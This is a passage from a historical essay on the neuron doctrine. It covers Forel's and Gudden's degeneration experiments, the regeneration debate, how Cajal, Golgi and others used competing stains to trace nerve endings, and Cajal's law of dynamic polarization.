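Forel's paper appeared about two months after the one in which His drew the same conclusion from embryos. Parent writes that Forel was upset to lose priority because his journal was slow, but calmed down when he saw that most scientists had ignored both papers. Garrison and colleagues list Forel as having formulated the neuron theory independently of His. Forel's evidence from injuries was also independent. His had followed fibers as they first formed, while Forel had looked at what disappeared when fibers were destroyed. Fodstad (2015) says Forel built on Gudden's observations.

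### What a continuous network would predict

Forel cut the axons of cells in the facial nucleus and saw a sharply limited loss, as expected if nerve cells are separate. In that case, only the cells whose own axons he cut should die, and a healthy cell may lie right beside a dead one. If the cells instead merged with their neighbors in a continuous network, the death of some would take away part of a substance that they all share. The damage should then spread beyond the nucleus and fade gradually with distance.

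This argument works well against Gerlach's network, in which neighboring cells merge through their dendrites, but less well against Golgi's. Golgi thought that each motor fiber comes straight from one cell, so he could also expect a cut facial nerve to harm the cells of the facial nucleus. His network was formed from the axons of a great many cells, and most of their cell bodies would have stayed healthy.

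In his Nobel lecture, Golgi called the proof that people had sought in Waller's law "completely worthless". He questioned the basis for applying the law to the unity of the cell. He also held that secondary degeneration, delayed damage away from an injury, is connected with a general effect on fairly large territories of the nervous system. And he saw no conflict between Waller's law and close connections between nerve cells through his network.

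Forel's experiment is a fair answer to the claim about large territories, at least for the motor nerves of the head. The other two points are harder to dismiss, because a severed fiber could die for lack of supply even if its far end had merged with a network. Golgi objected to using injuries as evidence that each cell is independent. He did not reject contact theory itself, since he too believed that a signal could pass between unfused fibers.

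Golgi also described an experiment by Achille Monti, who blocked small blood vessels in the brain and then used the black stain to examine the nerve cells nearby. The cells began to waste at the tips of their dendrites, and only in the dendrites that pointed toward the blocked vessel. Golgi cited this as evidence that dendrites feed the cell. It also means that damage can stop partway through a single cell, at least for a time, so the edge of an injury may not be the edge of a cell.

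A defender of the network could therefore suppose that each cell body nourishes a zone of the network around it. When a cell body dies, its zone dies too, while neighboring zones survive on their own supply. Such a continuous network would still give Forel's result, but only if each zone included one cell's body, dendrites and axon and excluded those of its neighbors. Separate cells explain that boundary without an extra assumption, which is a good reason to prefer them but does not refute the network. Although Forel could see that cells were missing, he could not have seen slight damage to the finest branches of the surviving cells where they had met or joined the dead ones.

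Waller's law explains why a fiber dies without its cell body, but in Forel's guinea pig the cell bodies died after losing their fibers. To explain this, the neuron doctrine needed its own extra assumption, that a nerve cell, especially a young one, depends on its axon or on whatever the axon reaches. With that assumption, the experiment is strong evidence that nerve cells live or die individually after an injury, but much weaker evidence that they never merge.

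### When the damage crosses

Sometimes the damage did reach the next cell. The best-known case was the pathway from the eye. Cells in the retina send axons to the lateral geniculate body, and cells there send axons to the visual cortex, so removing an eye does not cut the axon of any geniculate cell. Yet when Gudden removed the right eye of a newborn rabbit, the left geniculate body, where most of the fibers from that eye end, was later smaller than normal.

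Seguin reports similar results in other animals. In a pigeon that had lost an eye just after hatching, the optic lobe on the other side of the brain was much reduced eight weeks later. The effect also occurred in adults. Gudden examined the brain of a 73-year-old woman whom glaucoma had left blind in her right eye for four years, and found that the wasting extended to her left geniculate body. He stated as a general rule that the optic centers shrink when the retina is destroyed. This was a problem for contact theory, because Forel had chosen this relay station, the geniculate body, as his example of cells that touch without merging.

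Some of the shrinkage could occur without damage to the geniculate cells. The optic fibers that end among them take up space, so the region shrinks when those fibers disappear. Seguin's summary describes the size of the optic centers but not the number of cells in them.

Supporters of separate cells could attribute the remaining damage to disuse. A geniculate cell that no longer receives signals from the eye might waste away, as a muscle does when it loses its nerve. Waller had noticed mild wasting in his frogs, whose muscle fibers in the affected half of the tongue became paler and narrower within about six days of the cut. If nerve and muscle fibers only touch, as Forel believed, damage can cross from one cell to another without continuity between them.

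That reply makes the test one-sided if damage that stops at a cell's border counts as evidence for separate cells and damage that crosses the border does not count against them. Disuse becomes a better explanation if it also predicts where the damage will go. Damage should spread to cells that have lost their incoming signals, but not back to the cells that send signals to the injured ones. Consistent with this, Gudden concluded that removing the optic centers leaves the retina unharmed. In 1881 his assistant Bumm found an apparent exception in a rabbit, where the retina's layer of nerve fibers had wasted after an injury farther back in the pathway. But that layer consists of the axons that the injury had cut, and it was preserved in the one part of the retina whose fibers were still intact. So the loss followed the same pattern as Forel's and had not crossed backward into other cells.

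Gudden also pioneered a more direct way to study disuse, which was to deprive a young animal of sensation on one side, for instance by closing a nostril. Later results have been mixed. *Studies of Olfactory System Neural Plasticity* calls the role of sensory activity in maintaining the nervous system an "incredibly intractable problem". In the visual cortex, some patterns of organization develop normally without input from the eyes, while others in the same tissue require visual experience. Disuse therefore does change some nerve cells, but nobody could safely assume it was the cause in every case where damage had crossed.

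### Where new fibers come from

A cut nerve in a limb can recover, and anatomists argued for half a century about how. Waller thought new fibers grow out from the central stump, the part still connected to the cell bodies, much as they do in an embryo. The German physician Moriz Schiff disagreed in 1854, because patients sometimes regained the use of an injured nerve sooner than new fibers seemed able to cross the gap, and because he believed he could see old fibers surviving in the severed part. The French physiologists Jean-Marie Philippeaux and Alfred Vulpian argued that the severed stump regenerates by itself.

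Vulpian had a more general reason for thinking so. *The Degeneration and Regeneration of the Nerves* (1864), a report on his lectures, explains that a cut motor nerve still makes its muscle contract when someone stimulates the severed end. If repeated stimulation exhausts the nerve, it recovers after a rest. Vulpian inferred that a nerve fiber's powers belong to the fiber itself and do not come from the brain or spinal cord. But a severed fiber keeps these powers only for a limited time, so these observations do not show that it can survive alone.

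The French anatomist Louis Ranvier settled this first stage of the dispute by cutting cross-sections of the severed stump between the fourth and tenth days and finding that the axons had gone. Vulpian had stained the inside of the empty sheaths and mistaken the color for the remains of fibers. Barbara reports that Ranvier convinced Vulpian of the mistake.

In the early 1900s, Albrecht Bethe revived the claim that the severed part of a nerve could make new axons on its own. This mattered to the neuron doctrine because the severed part has no nerve cell bodies, so any axons it made would have to come from the sheath cells, as the chain theory held. Bethe and others repeated one of Vulpian's experiments, cutting a nerve and placing obstacles between the two ends to keep them from reuniting. Three or four months later, the severed part often contained many new fibers, although no visible strand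 connected it to the rest of the nerve.

Ramón y Cajal objected in his Nobel lecture that they had not examined the tissue in between carefully enough. Their stains could not color young fibers, which have no myelin. With the reduced silver stain, he and the Romanian neurologist Gheorghe Marinesco found a considerable number of fine fibers in the supposedly empty tissue. The fibers ran separately, rather than in a cord, through gaps in the muscle and connective tissue and reached the severed stump by long detours around obstacles. Golgi had warned that a better stain might reveal hidden connections between nerve cells, but the hidden fibers revealed by this better stain supported Golgi's opponents.

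Cajal also looked at much earlier stages, before any fiber could have crossed. He cut the sciatic nerve, the large nerve of the hind leg, in young rabbits, cats and dogs and examined it three days later. Many of the old fibers in the central stump had grown a thin, pale extension without myelin. He could follow the old fiber into its extension without a break, and the extension often branched in the scar and ended in a swelling like the growth cone of an embryonic nerve fiber. Perroncito, using the same stain in Golgi's laboratory, found that this sprouting starts as early as the second day. The sheath cells have not begun to multiply by then, so they could not have built the new fibers.

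Later, when the fibers entered the severed stump, the swellings at their tips pointed away from the spinal cord. Cajal also never found a break between the fibers in the stump and those in the scar, and there would be no reason to expect this continuity if the stump had made its own fibers. More than one stain supported the conclusion. Purpura, another of Golgi's pupils, reached it with Golgi's own method, and Krassin of St. Petersburg reached it with methylene blue, a dye that works quite differently from silver.

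Bethe and his allies were right that the severed stump is active, though it does not make axons. *Wallerian Degeneration and Nerve Regeneration* describes how its sheath cells change into a repair form and help clear away debris from the old fibers. The new fibers come from the central stump, and only if the nerve cell bodies survive.

Golgi accepted Perroncito's finding but denied that it favored the neuron doctrine. He thought that fibers growing from the center need not each belong to a single cell there, which is also why outgrowth in embryos had not persuaded him. This objection is weakest for motor fibers, since he himself traced each of them to one cell. It could then apply only to their side branches inside the spinal cord, and an experiment on a nerve in the leg could not show how those branches end.

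## What stained tissue showed about how fibers end

Work on embryos and injured nerves had not shown how the finest axon branches end in a mature brain. To find out, anatomists had to stain the branches and follow them to their tips.

### Staining before the sheath forms

Myelin hinders Golgi's stain, so an anatomist looking at an adult brain might see a cell and the start of its axon but not the rest of the axon.

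Cajal saw his first good slides made with the stain in 1887, when the psychiatrist Luis Simarro showed him some at his house in Madrid. He admired them but found the method unpredictable. According to De Carlos and Borrell (2007), in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi*, he made it more reliable by adjusting the time in the first bath to suit the region, the species and the age of the animal. He also put each block of tissue through the chemicals twice, which gave far better results. When he realized that most myelinated fibers still did not stain, he switched to young animals and embryos, in which the myelin sheath has not yet formed.

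Young tissue is also simpler. Cajal wrote that the nests of fibers around nerve cells start out plain and grow more intricate with age, so he could learn their basic arrangement in young tissue and then look for it in adult tissue. He had to choose the stage carefully, because an axon that is still growing has not reached its final ending.

Evidence from immature tissue was open to Golgi's old objection that cells which begin apart may join later. To answer it, Cajal needed a stain that worked on adult tissue.

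### Baskets, climbing fibers and mossy fibers

In 1888 Cajal published three papers on birds, one on the retina and two on the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain. The cerebellum suited him because its surface has the same three layers throughout. The outer layer is mostly fibers and dendrites, with some small star-shaped cells among them. The middle layer is a row of large neurons called Purkinje cells, whose dendrites spread up into the outer layer. The innermost layer contains a great many tiny granule cells.

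The axon of a small star-shaped cell runs through the outer layer and sends branches down to the Purkinje cells. These branches form a close-fitting nest around each Purkinje cell body, and the nest often tapers to a point at the bottom. Anatomists named the nests baskets and the star-shaped cells basket cells.

Two other kinds of fiber enter the cerebellum from elsewhere in the brain. A climbing fiber crosses the granule layer, reaches a Purkinje cell, and runs up the trunk and main branches of its dendrites, like ivy on a tree. A mossy fiber ends in the granule layer, where it swells into knotty rosettes. In 1894 Cajal reported that the finger-like dendrites of the granule cells meet these rosettes in small areas without cell nuclei. He recalled in his Nobel lecture that the climbing and mossy fibers had done much to persuade him of the neuron doctrine.

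He did not see the branches of two axons join anywhere in this tissue. He had also searched the brains of humans, monkeys and dogs, and found fibers that interlaced densely without forming a net. In his first paper of 1888 he concluded that each nerve cell was "an absolutely autonomous physiological canton".

Golgi looked at the baskets and disagreed. He said he had verified that the fibers only pass near the Purkinje cells on their way to a rich network in the granule layer. A light microscope could settle this disagreement, because a fiber that continues into the next layer runs many micrometers past the cell, far more than the 200-nanometer resolution limit. Settling it required a stain that both men could trust to color the whole fiber, but not a view of the gap at a synapse.

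Golgi and Cajal also disagreed about the sensory fibers of the spinal cord, which Golgi thought reached nerve cells only through the network. Cajal found that each fiber splits into a Y as it enters the cord. One branch runs up and the other down, and both give off side branches at right angles. Some of these go straight to the motor cells and end around their bodies and dendrites. If he was right, an anatomist could trace a sensory fiber to an identifiable destination along a route that didn't pass through any network.

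### Why a fitted ending suggested contact

Ramón y Cajal argued that such elaborate endings are "incomprehensible within the hypothesis of continuity". If one cell is continuous with the next, a single bridge should be enough to carry a signal, and wrapping a fiber around a cell body or along its dendrites would serve no purpose. If instead the signal has to pass from one surface to another, a larger area of contact could help, and the ending should follow the shape of the cell beneath it. The baskets and climbing fibers fit this description. Cajal compared the climbing fiber to a motor nerve ending on a muscle fiber, which Forel had already used to argue that a nerve can act on a cell without merging with it.

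"Incomprehensible" was too strong, though. In a network, a fiber might follow a dendrite closely because the two fuse at several points instead of one. Cajal supposed that a granular cement, or some special conducting substance, held the two surfaces together, and he did not claim to see an empty space between them.

The positions of the endings were harder for Golgi to explain. Cajal reported that axon branches always end against the bodies and dendrites of other cells, and that contacts never form among axon branches alone. Golgi's network consisted mainly of axon branches, so they should have met one another. Golgi also thought that dendrites mainly fed the cell, so there was no obvious reason for incoming fibers to end on them so consistently.

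### Other observers and other stains

Few people believed Cajal at first. The Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten, quoted by DeFelipe, remembered him surrounded by "smiles of incredulity" at a congress in Berlin in October 1889. Cajal had brought his best slides and his own microscope, and he took Albert von Kölliker, the leading German histologist, into a corner to look at them. Within months Kölliker had confirmed the findings in his own laboratory. Gustaf Retzius in Stockholm, Lenhossék and Van Gehuchten also reported the Y-shaped division of the sensory fibers. Cajal gave Kölliker and Lenhossék most of the credit for showing that some side branches reach the motor cells.

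These confirmations made it unlikely that Cajal had invented the endings, picked a few unrepresentative slides or lost track of fibers in a thick section. They were less useful as a check on the stain. Kölliker had told Cajal in Berlin that he would repeat the work with Cajal's own procedure, so if silver chromate regularly stopped short of the end of a fiber, it would have done so in Würzburg as well as in Barcelona. To rule out that error, anatomists needed a stain that worked by different chemistry.

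| Method | Main chemicals | What it colors |
|---|---|---|
| Golgi | Potassium dichromate and silver nitrate | A few whole cells |
| Golgi-Cox (1891) | Potassium dichromate and mercuric chloride | A few whole cells |
| Ehrlich (1886) | Methylene blue, an organic dye | Cells and fibers in living or very fresh tissue |
| Reduced silver | Silver nitrate and a reducing agent | Neurofibrils, the fine threads inside nerve cells |

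The Cox method replaces the silver in Golgi's method with mercury but keeps the dichromate, so it is only a partial check on Golgi's. Reduced silver also uses silver but colors a different part of the cell. Methylene blue shares no ingredient with the others. Paul Ehrlich first used it on nerves by injecting it into the blood vessels of living animals, and Dogiel later adapted it for thin slices of fresh brain. Its pictures looked much like Golgi's, which made the two methods easy to compare.

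The baskets passed this test. Ramón y Cajal reported that he and Dogiel had both seen the basket fibers touching the Purkinje cells in tissue stained with methylene blue. Dogiel's agreement is stronger evidence than most, because he had drawn retinal cells joined by a shared dendrite and had no stake in Cajal being right. Cajal, Max Bielschowsky and others then saw the baskets again with stains for neurofibrils.

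Reduced silver also showed both sides of a contact on the same slide, because it colored the threads in the nest and in the cell body. Golgi's method colors only 1 to 5 percent of cells. If each cell took Golgi's stain independently, both cells in a touching pair would turn black in only one case in 400 to one in 10,000. Nobody knows whether cells stain that randomly, but the figures explain why an anatomist would often see a black basket around an empty space, or a black cell with nothing around it.

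Stains also showed how fibers end in adults. Golgi had discovered that the axon of a Purkinje cell sends side branches back up toward the outer layer, but for years nobody could tell how they ended. With reduced silver, Cajal followed them in dogs and humans to tiny rings on the dendrites of other Purkinje cells. In the spinal cord, he had seen small swellings at the tips of axon branches in embryos and very young animals. Held and Leopold Auerbach found well-developed swellings of the same kind in adult mammals. The endings were therefore still present in the adult nests, and easier to see than in young animals, rather than absorbed into a net.

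### The dispute over dendritic spines

A smaller dispute, over whether dendrites have spines, shows how much a second stain could help settle. In his first paper of 1888, Cajal described short thorns on the dendrites of Purkinje cells and named them spines. At first he suspected they were only silver deposited unevenly on the surface. Kölliker and Golgi continued to believe something similar, and Golgi drew his dendrites smooth.

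*The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015) traces how anatomists resolved whether spines were real or stray crystals of stain. Spines also appeared with Cox's mercury stain. Both methods showed them on the same parts of the dendrites in every species, and never on the cell body or the first part of the axon, where stray crystals would be expected too. In 1895, however, the anatomist Meyer reported that he could not find the spines with methylene blue, the one stain with a truly different chemistry.

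Cajal repeated Meyer's procedure and found that it left the dendrites too pale for anyone to see spines on them. He then changed the procedure, using improvements by Dogiel and Bethe, and the spines appeared. Adjusting a method until it gives the expected answer is risky, but the pale dendrites were a reason to distrust the first result whether or not spines existed, and several other researchers later saw spines with methylene blue. Golgi drew them in 1901 but did not mention them in the text.

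Once everyone could see the spines, the disagreement was over what they were. Cajal thought that axons touch them. Bethe thought they were the starting points of a network running through the gray matter. Held thought they were the ends of axons, incompletely stained and fused to the dendrite. Cajal replied to Held that neurofibril stains color the finest axon endings but never the spines, so the spines could not be axon endings. This argument did not rule out a fusion between an axon and a spine, and that question stayed open until George Gray photographed the synapses on spines with an electron microscope in 1959.

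### Jellyfish and other sea animals

Some of the earliest evidence for separate fibers came from jellyfish. In the summer of 1877 Edward Schäfer, a physiologist at University College London, looked for nerves in them at the request of his friend George Romanes. He stained the tissue with gold chloride and followed individual fibers through it. Bock reports that Schäfer was struck to find each fiber "entirely distinct" from the others and nowhere continuous with them. Schäfer did not mention the reticular theory and seems to have had no stake in it. Gerlach had seen a network using gold chloride, one of the stains he had introduced, although in very different animals.

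Fridtjof Nansen, later famous as a polar explorer, argued against the theory. He was curator at the museum in Bergen and studied the nervous systems of simple animals from the nearby fjords. In April 1886 he went to Pavia, where Golgi worked, to learn the black stain. In his monograph, published the next year, he argued that if nerve cells usually communicate through direct joins, then joins should be common, and a person who examines enough slides should find some. Nansen had examined a great many slides and had not found a join that he considered beyond doubt. He concluded that direct joins between the processes of nerve cells do not exist "as a rule".

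Nansen and Cajal both used silver chromate, so Nansen's result is not a separate chemical check on Cajal's. It does show that someone could learn the method from Golgi and reach the opposite conclusion from him, a year before Cajal published. Yet Golgi cited Nansen in support of his own view, as a researcher who had located nervous activity in the network of fibrils rather than in the cells. A researcher could deny that cells join directly and still believe that the important activity happens in the network between them.

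Some invertebrates also seemed not to fit the pattern. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington, whom DeFelipe quotes, had the work of Apáthy and Bethe in mind when he accepted that many invertebrate nerve cells appeared to be "actually continuous one with another". He thought the evidence for a dividing surface between cells was better in vertebrates.

### Threads that seemed to cross the border

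Apáthy published his main study of neurofibrils, the threads inside nerve cells, in 1897. He reported that in worms these threads passed from cell to cell. If they did, Golgi's stain could never have revealed it, because the stain fills a cell with an opaque deposit that hides them.

Apáthy took these threads to be the part of the nerve cell that conducts. Garbowski wrote in *Apathy's Lehre von den leitenden Nervenelementen*, a long review of the study, that Apáthy did not argue for this, and that Cajal, Golgi and most other histologists at the time assumed the same. Apáthy replied in *Bemerkungen zu Garbowski's Darstellung meiner Lehre von den leitenden Nervenelementen* that he could not recognize his own work in the review. He insisted that he had written about where the conducting element lies in relation to the cells, and had not proposed a theory of how nerves develop or how impulses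 circulate.

Bethe extended the idea. Schröder's 1899 review of the new literature included two papers by Bethe from 1898, one on the shore crab and the other on fibrils in the nerve cells of humans and other vertebrates. In Bethe's view, the fibrils stay separate and pass through a cell without branching, often from one dendrite straight into another. The cell body would then be little more than a place where fibrils cross. He also described a fine net on the surface of nerve cells, which he thought linked the endings of incoming axons to the fibrils inside.

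In July 1907, Cajal replied to the rector of the University of Granada, who had written about the "decadence of the neuron". Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou translated his article in *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (2013). Cajal wrote that newer stains showed the fibrils joining into a mesh inside the cell, and that Bethe's method had colored only the thick ones. He added that the fibrils form loops inside the endings on muscle, so if they alone carried the impulse, it would go round the loop and travel back to where it came from.

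These points damaged Bethe's picture of separate wires but had little bearing on whether cells fuse, because a mesh can cross the border between cells as easily as a bundle can. Cajal's evidence for the mesh was also open to challenge. In his lecture, Golgi quoted the anatomist Jäderholm, who believed such meshes were artifacts that formed when the cell's contents clumped together and took up the stain. Jäderholm thought this happened most often with Donaggio's method, less often with Cajal's, and very rarely with Bethe's.

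Cajal had a stronger answer on the surface net. Bethe had lent him the original slides, and with better lenses Cajal found that Bethe's procedure had not colored the axon endings and that Bethe had mistaken the net for them. Where the net seemed to connect with the fibrils inside the cell, Cajal saw one lying over the other. Methylene blue sometimes colored the net by itself, and it then looked like a membrane with round holes, separate from the fibers outside and the fibrils inside. As Partsalis and colleagues translate him, Cajal added that the best stains for neurofibrils never colored the net, which would be strange if it were made of nerve.

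Golgi did not support Bethe either. He had described this net himself and regarded it as a sheath, and he complained that others had confused it with his diffuse nerve network. He refused to apply Apáthy's worm results to vertebrates, and he doubted that all the threads in Bethe's and Donaggio's pictures of vertebrate cells were nervous. He said the various methods might be converging on the truth, but their paths "are still not united", which he took as a reason to draw no conclusion for or against the neuron doctrine. That still left the two researchers who seemed to have the most direct evidence of continuity without his support.

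Cajal could argue that fibrils in vertebrates do not cross from one cell to another, but his slides of mammals and birds could not show whether this was also true of the worms Apáthy had studied. The neuron doctrine was therefore less secure as a claim about all animals than as a claim about vertebrates.

### Held and the last point of contact

Held accepted most of what Cajal had described. He was a skilled observer whom Parker credits with identifying the calyx, a large axon ending in the hearing pathway, and Cajal listed him among those who had confirmed how mossy fibers end. But Held believed that an axon's ending fuses with the cell it rests on. In the early 1900s he, Emil Holmgren and Max Wolff used Cajal's own silver stain to argue that neurofibrils run from the small swellings at the tips of axons into the cell underneath.

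Ramón y Cajal dismissed these apparent connections as "accidental images". He had looked for them with five different neurofibril stains and had never found one as clear as the free endings. If a few did exist, he said, they would be negligible compared with the nearly infinite number of free endings that he and others had seen.

The comparison was unfair because a free ending is easy to recognize in clear tissue, while a fusion of the kind Held described would lie exactly where a light microscope cannot distinguish contact from continuity. We would therefore expect to see no clear fusions whether Held was right or wrong, however many endings were examined. Guillery, in *Early electron microscopic observations of synaptic structures in the cerebral cortex*, writes that the electron microscope eventually confirmed some of the reticularists' observations, even as it showed that the cells are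 separate.

### When a stain stops short

A stain may stop before the fiber does, so Cajal could not assume that his stains reached the ends of fibers. Golgi's method failed where myelin covered the fiber, Meyer's version of methylene blue had not shown spines, and older stains had missed the young fibers in injured nerves.

The pattern of the endings was Cajal's best defense against the objection that the stain stopped before the fiber did. Stained fibers repeatedly ended in the same places, in baskets around Purkinje cells or rosettes among granule cells, even in young tissue that had no myelin. If the stain stopped by chance, the endings should be scattered along the fibers, some of them far from any cell. If it stopped because of myelin, they should be less common in young animals. Methylene blue and silver chromate also fail for different reasons, so it would be a remarkable coincidence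 if both regularly stopped at the surface of the same kind of cell.

The stains could all fail in the same way. A branch might narrow at its tip to a thread too thin to hold a visible amount of any stain. Silver chromate, methylene blue and reduced silver would then all stop at the same spot, and the thread would go unseen. Such narrowing is quite likely to occur just where an ending meets a cell, so the regular pattern would not expose it. More stains would help little unless one of them could color much thinner structures.

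This possibility matters more for some versions of the network than for others. Golgi said he had seen a large network that filled whole layers of the brain. Its fibers had to merge in open tissue, over distances that a light microscope can easily show, so different observers using different stains should have been able to find the same meshes. But Cajal pointed out in 1907 that the networks of Golgi, Bethe, Dogiel and Held bore little resemblance to one another, whereas the baskets looked much the same with every stain that showed them. Held's theory needed only a thread across a gap too small to see. It was compatible with the routes Cajal had traced and concerned only what happened at the end of each fiber.

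## What the shape of nerve cells suggested about direction

In Cajal's slides, axon branches always ended on the bodies and dendrites of other cells. This suggested to him that dendrites take signals in and axons send them out. No stain could show a signal moving, so he inferred its direction from the shapes of the cells and the places where they met.

### The law of dynamic polarization

A motor neuron's axon runs from the spinal cord to a muscle, so its signals must travel away from the cell body. DeFelipe reports that anatomists in the 1880s generally expected the same of other axons and thought that dendrites nourished the cell. In his memoirs, Cajal asked whether an impulse spreads through a neuron in all directions, as sound or light does, or always in one direction, "like water in a watermill".

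By 1889 Ramón y Cajal thought that at least some dendrites receive signals. His examples were the Purkinje cells and the mitral cells, large neurons that pass on signals about smell. But he admitted in *Physiologic Inferences from the Morphology and Connectivity of Neurons* that he was still wavering then between one-way and two-way conduction. Van Gehuchten, drawing on Cajal's findings, then suggested a general rule, which Cajal published in 1891 and which became known as the law of dynamic polarization. In its first version, signals travel toward the cell body in the dendrites and away from it in the axon. Each neuron therefore has a receiving part (the dendrites and cell body), a conducting part (the axon) and a part that passes the signal on (the axon's final branches). In 1891 Waldeyer still thought that sensory impulses could travel either way.

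The idea that nerve impulses travel in only one direction predates the law of dynamic polarization. Berlucchi (1999), in *Some aspects of the history of the law of dynamic polarization*, credits the American psychologist William James with first proposing that impulses pass from sensory cells to motor cells and never back. James's rule applied to whole pathways, whereas Cajal and Van Gehuchten assigned a direction to each part of a cell.

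### Following a signal through the retina

Ramón y Cajal began with organs in which everyone knew where the signal started. In the retina, light acts on the rods and cones, and the signal travels to the brain through the optic nerve. He described three rows of nerve cells between these two points, with a layer of connections between successive rows.

The rods and cones form the first row. Each sends a process inward to the first layer of connections, where a rod's process ends in a small sphere and a cone's in a cone-shaped foot. Light starts the signal in these cells, so the signal can reach the rest of the retina only through their inner ends.

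Those ends touch the outer processes of the bipolar cells, which form the second row. One type of bipolar cell connects with rods and another with cones. A bipolar cell receives the signal at its outer end, so it must pass the signal on at its inner end, in the second layer of connections.

There the signal reaches the dendrites of the ganglion cells, the third row. Each ganglion cell has an axon that runs through the optic nerve and ends in free branches in the brain. The signal must enter the ganglion cell through its dendrites and leave through its axon.

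The ganglion cell is the best test of the law because an anatomist could tell its dendrites from its axon by their appearance. A bipolar cell's two processes are harder to tell apart this way, and calling the outer one a dendrite because it receives the signal would make the law true by definition.

Two other pathways supported the same conclusion. Cells in the lining of the nose send axons to the olfactory bulb, where they meet the dendrites of mitral cells, and the mitral cells' axons continue into the brain. In the motor pathway, which is known to end at muscle, large cells in the motor cortex send axons down to the spinal cord, where they meet the dendrites of motor neurons, whose axons end on muscle.

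Cajal and Dogiel also found fibers in the retina that don't belong to this chain. These axons enter from the brain and end in short branches against the amacrine cells, which lie near the second layer of connections. We can't tell which way these fibers conduct from where light enters. But if axons always carry signals toward their final branches, these must carry signals from the brain to the eye. Cajal accepted this but could not say what the signals were for.

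He used the law in the same way in the rest of the brain, where the starting point was usually unknown. If dendrites received and axons transmitted wherever he could check, he argued, then "by analogy we would have attained a rule" for the other cells. In the cerebellum, the stains showed only which parts touched, and he used the law to infer the order in which a signal passed through them. A mossy fiber brings the signal to the dendrites of a granule cell. The granule cell's axon climbs to the outer layer and splits into a long fiber that touches the dendrites of many Purkinje cells, and the Purkinje cells' axons carry the signal out.

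### The cell with a single fiber

The sensory cells of the spinal ganglia didn't fit this pattern. In a mammal, a single fiber leaves the cell body and soon splits in a T, with one arm running to the skin and the other to the spinal cord. The arm from the skin looks like an axon, with a myelin sheath, yet it carries signals toward the cell body. If every signal had to pass through the cell body, the short stem of the T would also have to carry it in and then out again.

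Barberis (2018), in *Cajal's Law of Dynamic Polarization*, follows Cajal's attempts to solve the problem. In 1891 Cajal argued that the arm to the skin is really a dendrite. In fish, and in the embryos of birds and mammals, these cells have two separate processes, one at each end, and the outer one looks more like a dendrite. As the bird or mammal develops, the two processes draw together until they share a stem. Golgi rejected this argument because it treated the arm's myelin sheath as a minor detail, present only because the arm is so long. An editorial note in the English edition of Cajal's treatise says that Cajal classed such processes as dendrites purely because of the direction in which they conduct. That is a little harsh, since he did use evidence from embryos and other animals, but he did risk circular reasoning.

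Even if the arm was a dendrite, the two-way stem was still a problem for the law. So was a cell in the optic lobe of birds, whose axon starts partway up a long dendrite, far from the cell body, and then bends over like the top of a shepherd's crook. A signal that entered near the cell body would have to travel outward along the dendrite to reach the axon, which the law did not allow.

In 1897 Cajal accepted that the law, as he had stated it, was wrong. In the revised version, the dendrites and cell body conduct toward the axon, and the axon conducts away from both. A signal therefore does not have to pass through the cell body. It can go from the skin straight across the top of the T to the spinal cord in a ganglion cell, or from the dendrite directly into the axon in the crook-shaped cell.

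Two years later he added that a signal takes the shortest path from its point of entry to the start of the axon. He thought this explained the cells' odd shapes. In a stingray's ganglion, fibers wind among the cell bodies in their way. In a cat's, the cell bodies have moved to the edge and the fibers run straight through the middle, which saves time and material.

Van Gehuchten rejected the shortcut. He thought the stem of the T held two bundles of fibrils, one leading to the cell body and one back. The Italian researcher Ernesto Lugaro supported him with stained sections in which the fibrils turned into the stem instead of crossing the fork. Golgi reported much the same and could see no direct path from one arm to the other. Cajal replied that methylene blue showed no double bundle at the fork, and that in embryos he had often seen neurofibrils bridging the two arms. He also doubted that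 anyone knew whether the fibrils carried the impulse.

The best support for Cajal came from an experiment by Bethe, one of the neuron doctrine's chief opponents. Bethe separated some of a crab's motor axons from their cell bodies but left the axons' links with sensory fibers in place. Cajal reports that the crab's reflexes changed little at first, weakened after a few days, and finally disappeared. The cell body therefore kept the fibers alive but did not need to handle each signal. Cajal could only predict the same result in mammals, but much later, electrical recordings from mammalian sensory cells supported him. When an impulse did enter the cell body, it arrived considerably after the impulse had reached the far end of the axon.

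Van Gehuchten complained that Cajal had given up the physiological unity of the neuron. That would be true only if the cell body were the whole cell. A neuron can receive and send signals as one unit even if its cell body lies off their main route. According to Barberis, Cajal later blamed his delay in correcting the law on the habit of equating the cell with its body.

In his Nobel lecture, Cajal said that in twenty-five years he had never met a fact that contradicted his conclusions. This is true of the law only in its revised version, in which signals in dendrites move toward "the cell or axon". *Axons emanating from dendrites* (Triarhou, 2014) describes recent work on rodents that fits that version well. In about half of the main cells in one part of the hippocampus, the axon starts from a dendrite, and signals arriving on that dendrite trigger an impulse more easily than signals arriving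 elsewhere.

### Golgi and the feeding of the cell

Golgi's wider objection was that dendrites feed the cell, which he had inferred from the way many of them end. He asked how they could serve only to receive impulses when some even grew into the membranes that cover the brain. In the cerebellum of young birds, he could easily find dendrites that ended in a swelling against a blood vessel in these membranes.

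He also looked at nerve cells that have no dendrites. In some giant nerve cells of the anglerfish, blood vessels push into the cell body and come close to the nucleus. Certain midbrain cells without dendrites have a network of capillaries around them. Both are what one would expect if dendrites normally bring in nourishment and cells without them have to get it some other way.

Golgi found what seemed to be similar evidence in the brain of a patient with chorea, a disorder that causes jerky movements. Calcium deposits in the Purkinje cells were much more common in the fine outer branches of the dendrites than in the thick branches, the cell body or the axon. He inferred that the damage had started at the tips, as it had in Monti's experiments with blocked blood vessels.

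All this makes it plausible that dendrites help feed the cell, but it does not rule out that they also receive signals. In 1897 the Hungarian neurologist Karl Schaffer went further than Golgi, arguing that dendrites only nourish the cell and that the cell receives signals through the side branches of its axon.

Cajal had good answers to Schaffer. The ganglion cells of the retina have no such side branches, so on Schaffer's view they would have no way to receive anything. Mitral cells send dendrites to where the fibers from the nose end, even in fish, amphibians and reptiles, which have few or no capillaries there. Schaffer's view also left the baskets around Purkinje cells without a purpose. Golgi thought that the signal in the olfactory bulb passed through a nerve network instead, but Cajal notes that the anatomists Kölliker and Blanes looked for this network and could not confirm it.

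Golgi had also found that glial cells, the supporting cells of the brain, often touch both blood vessels and neurons. According to DeFelipe, this led Golgi to suggest that glial cells mainly feed the nerve cells. If so, a dendrite's contact with a blood vessel was a weak reason to think that dendrites had to feed them too.

### Whether the law was evidence for separate cells

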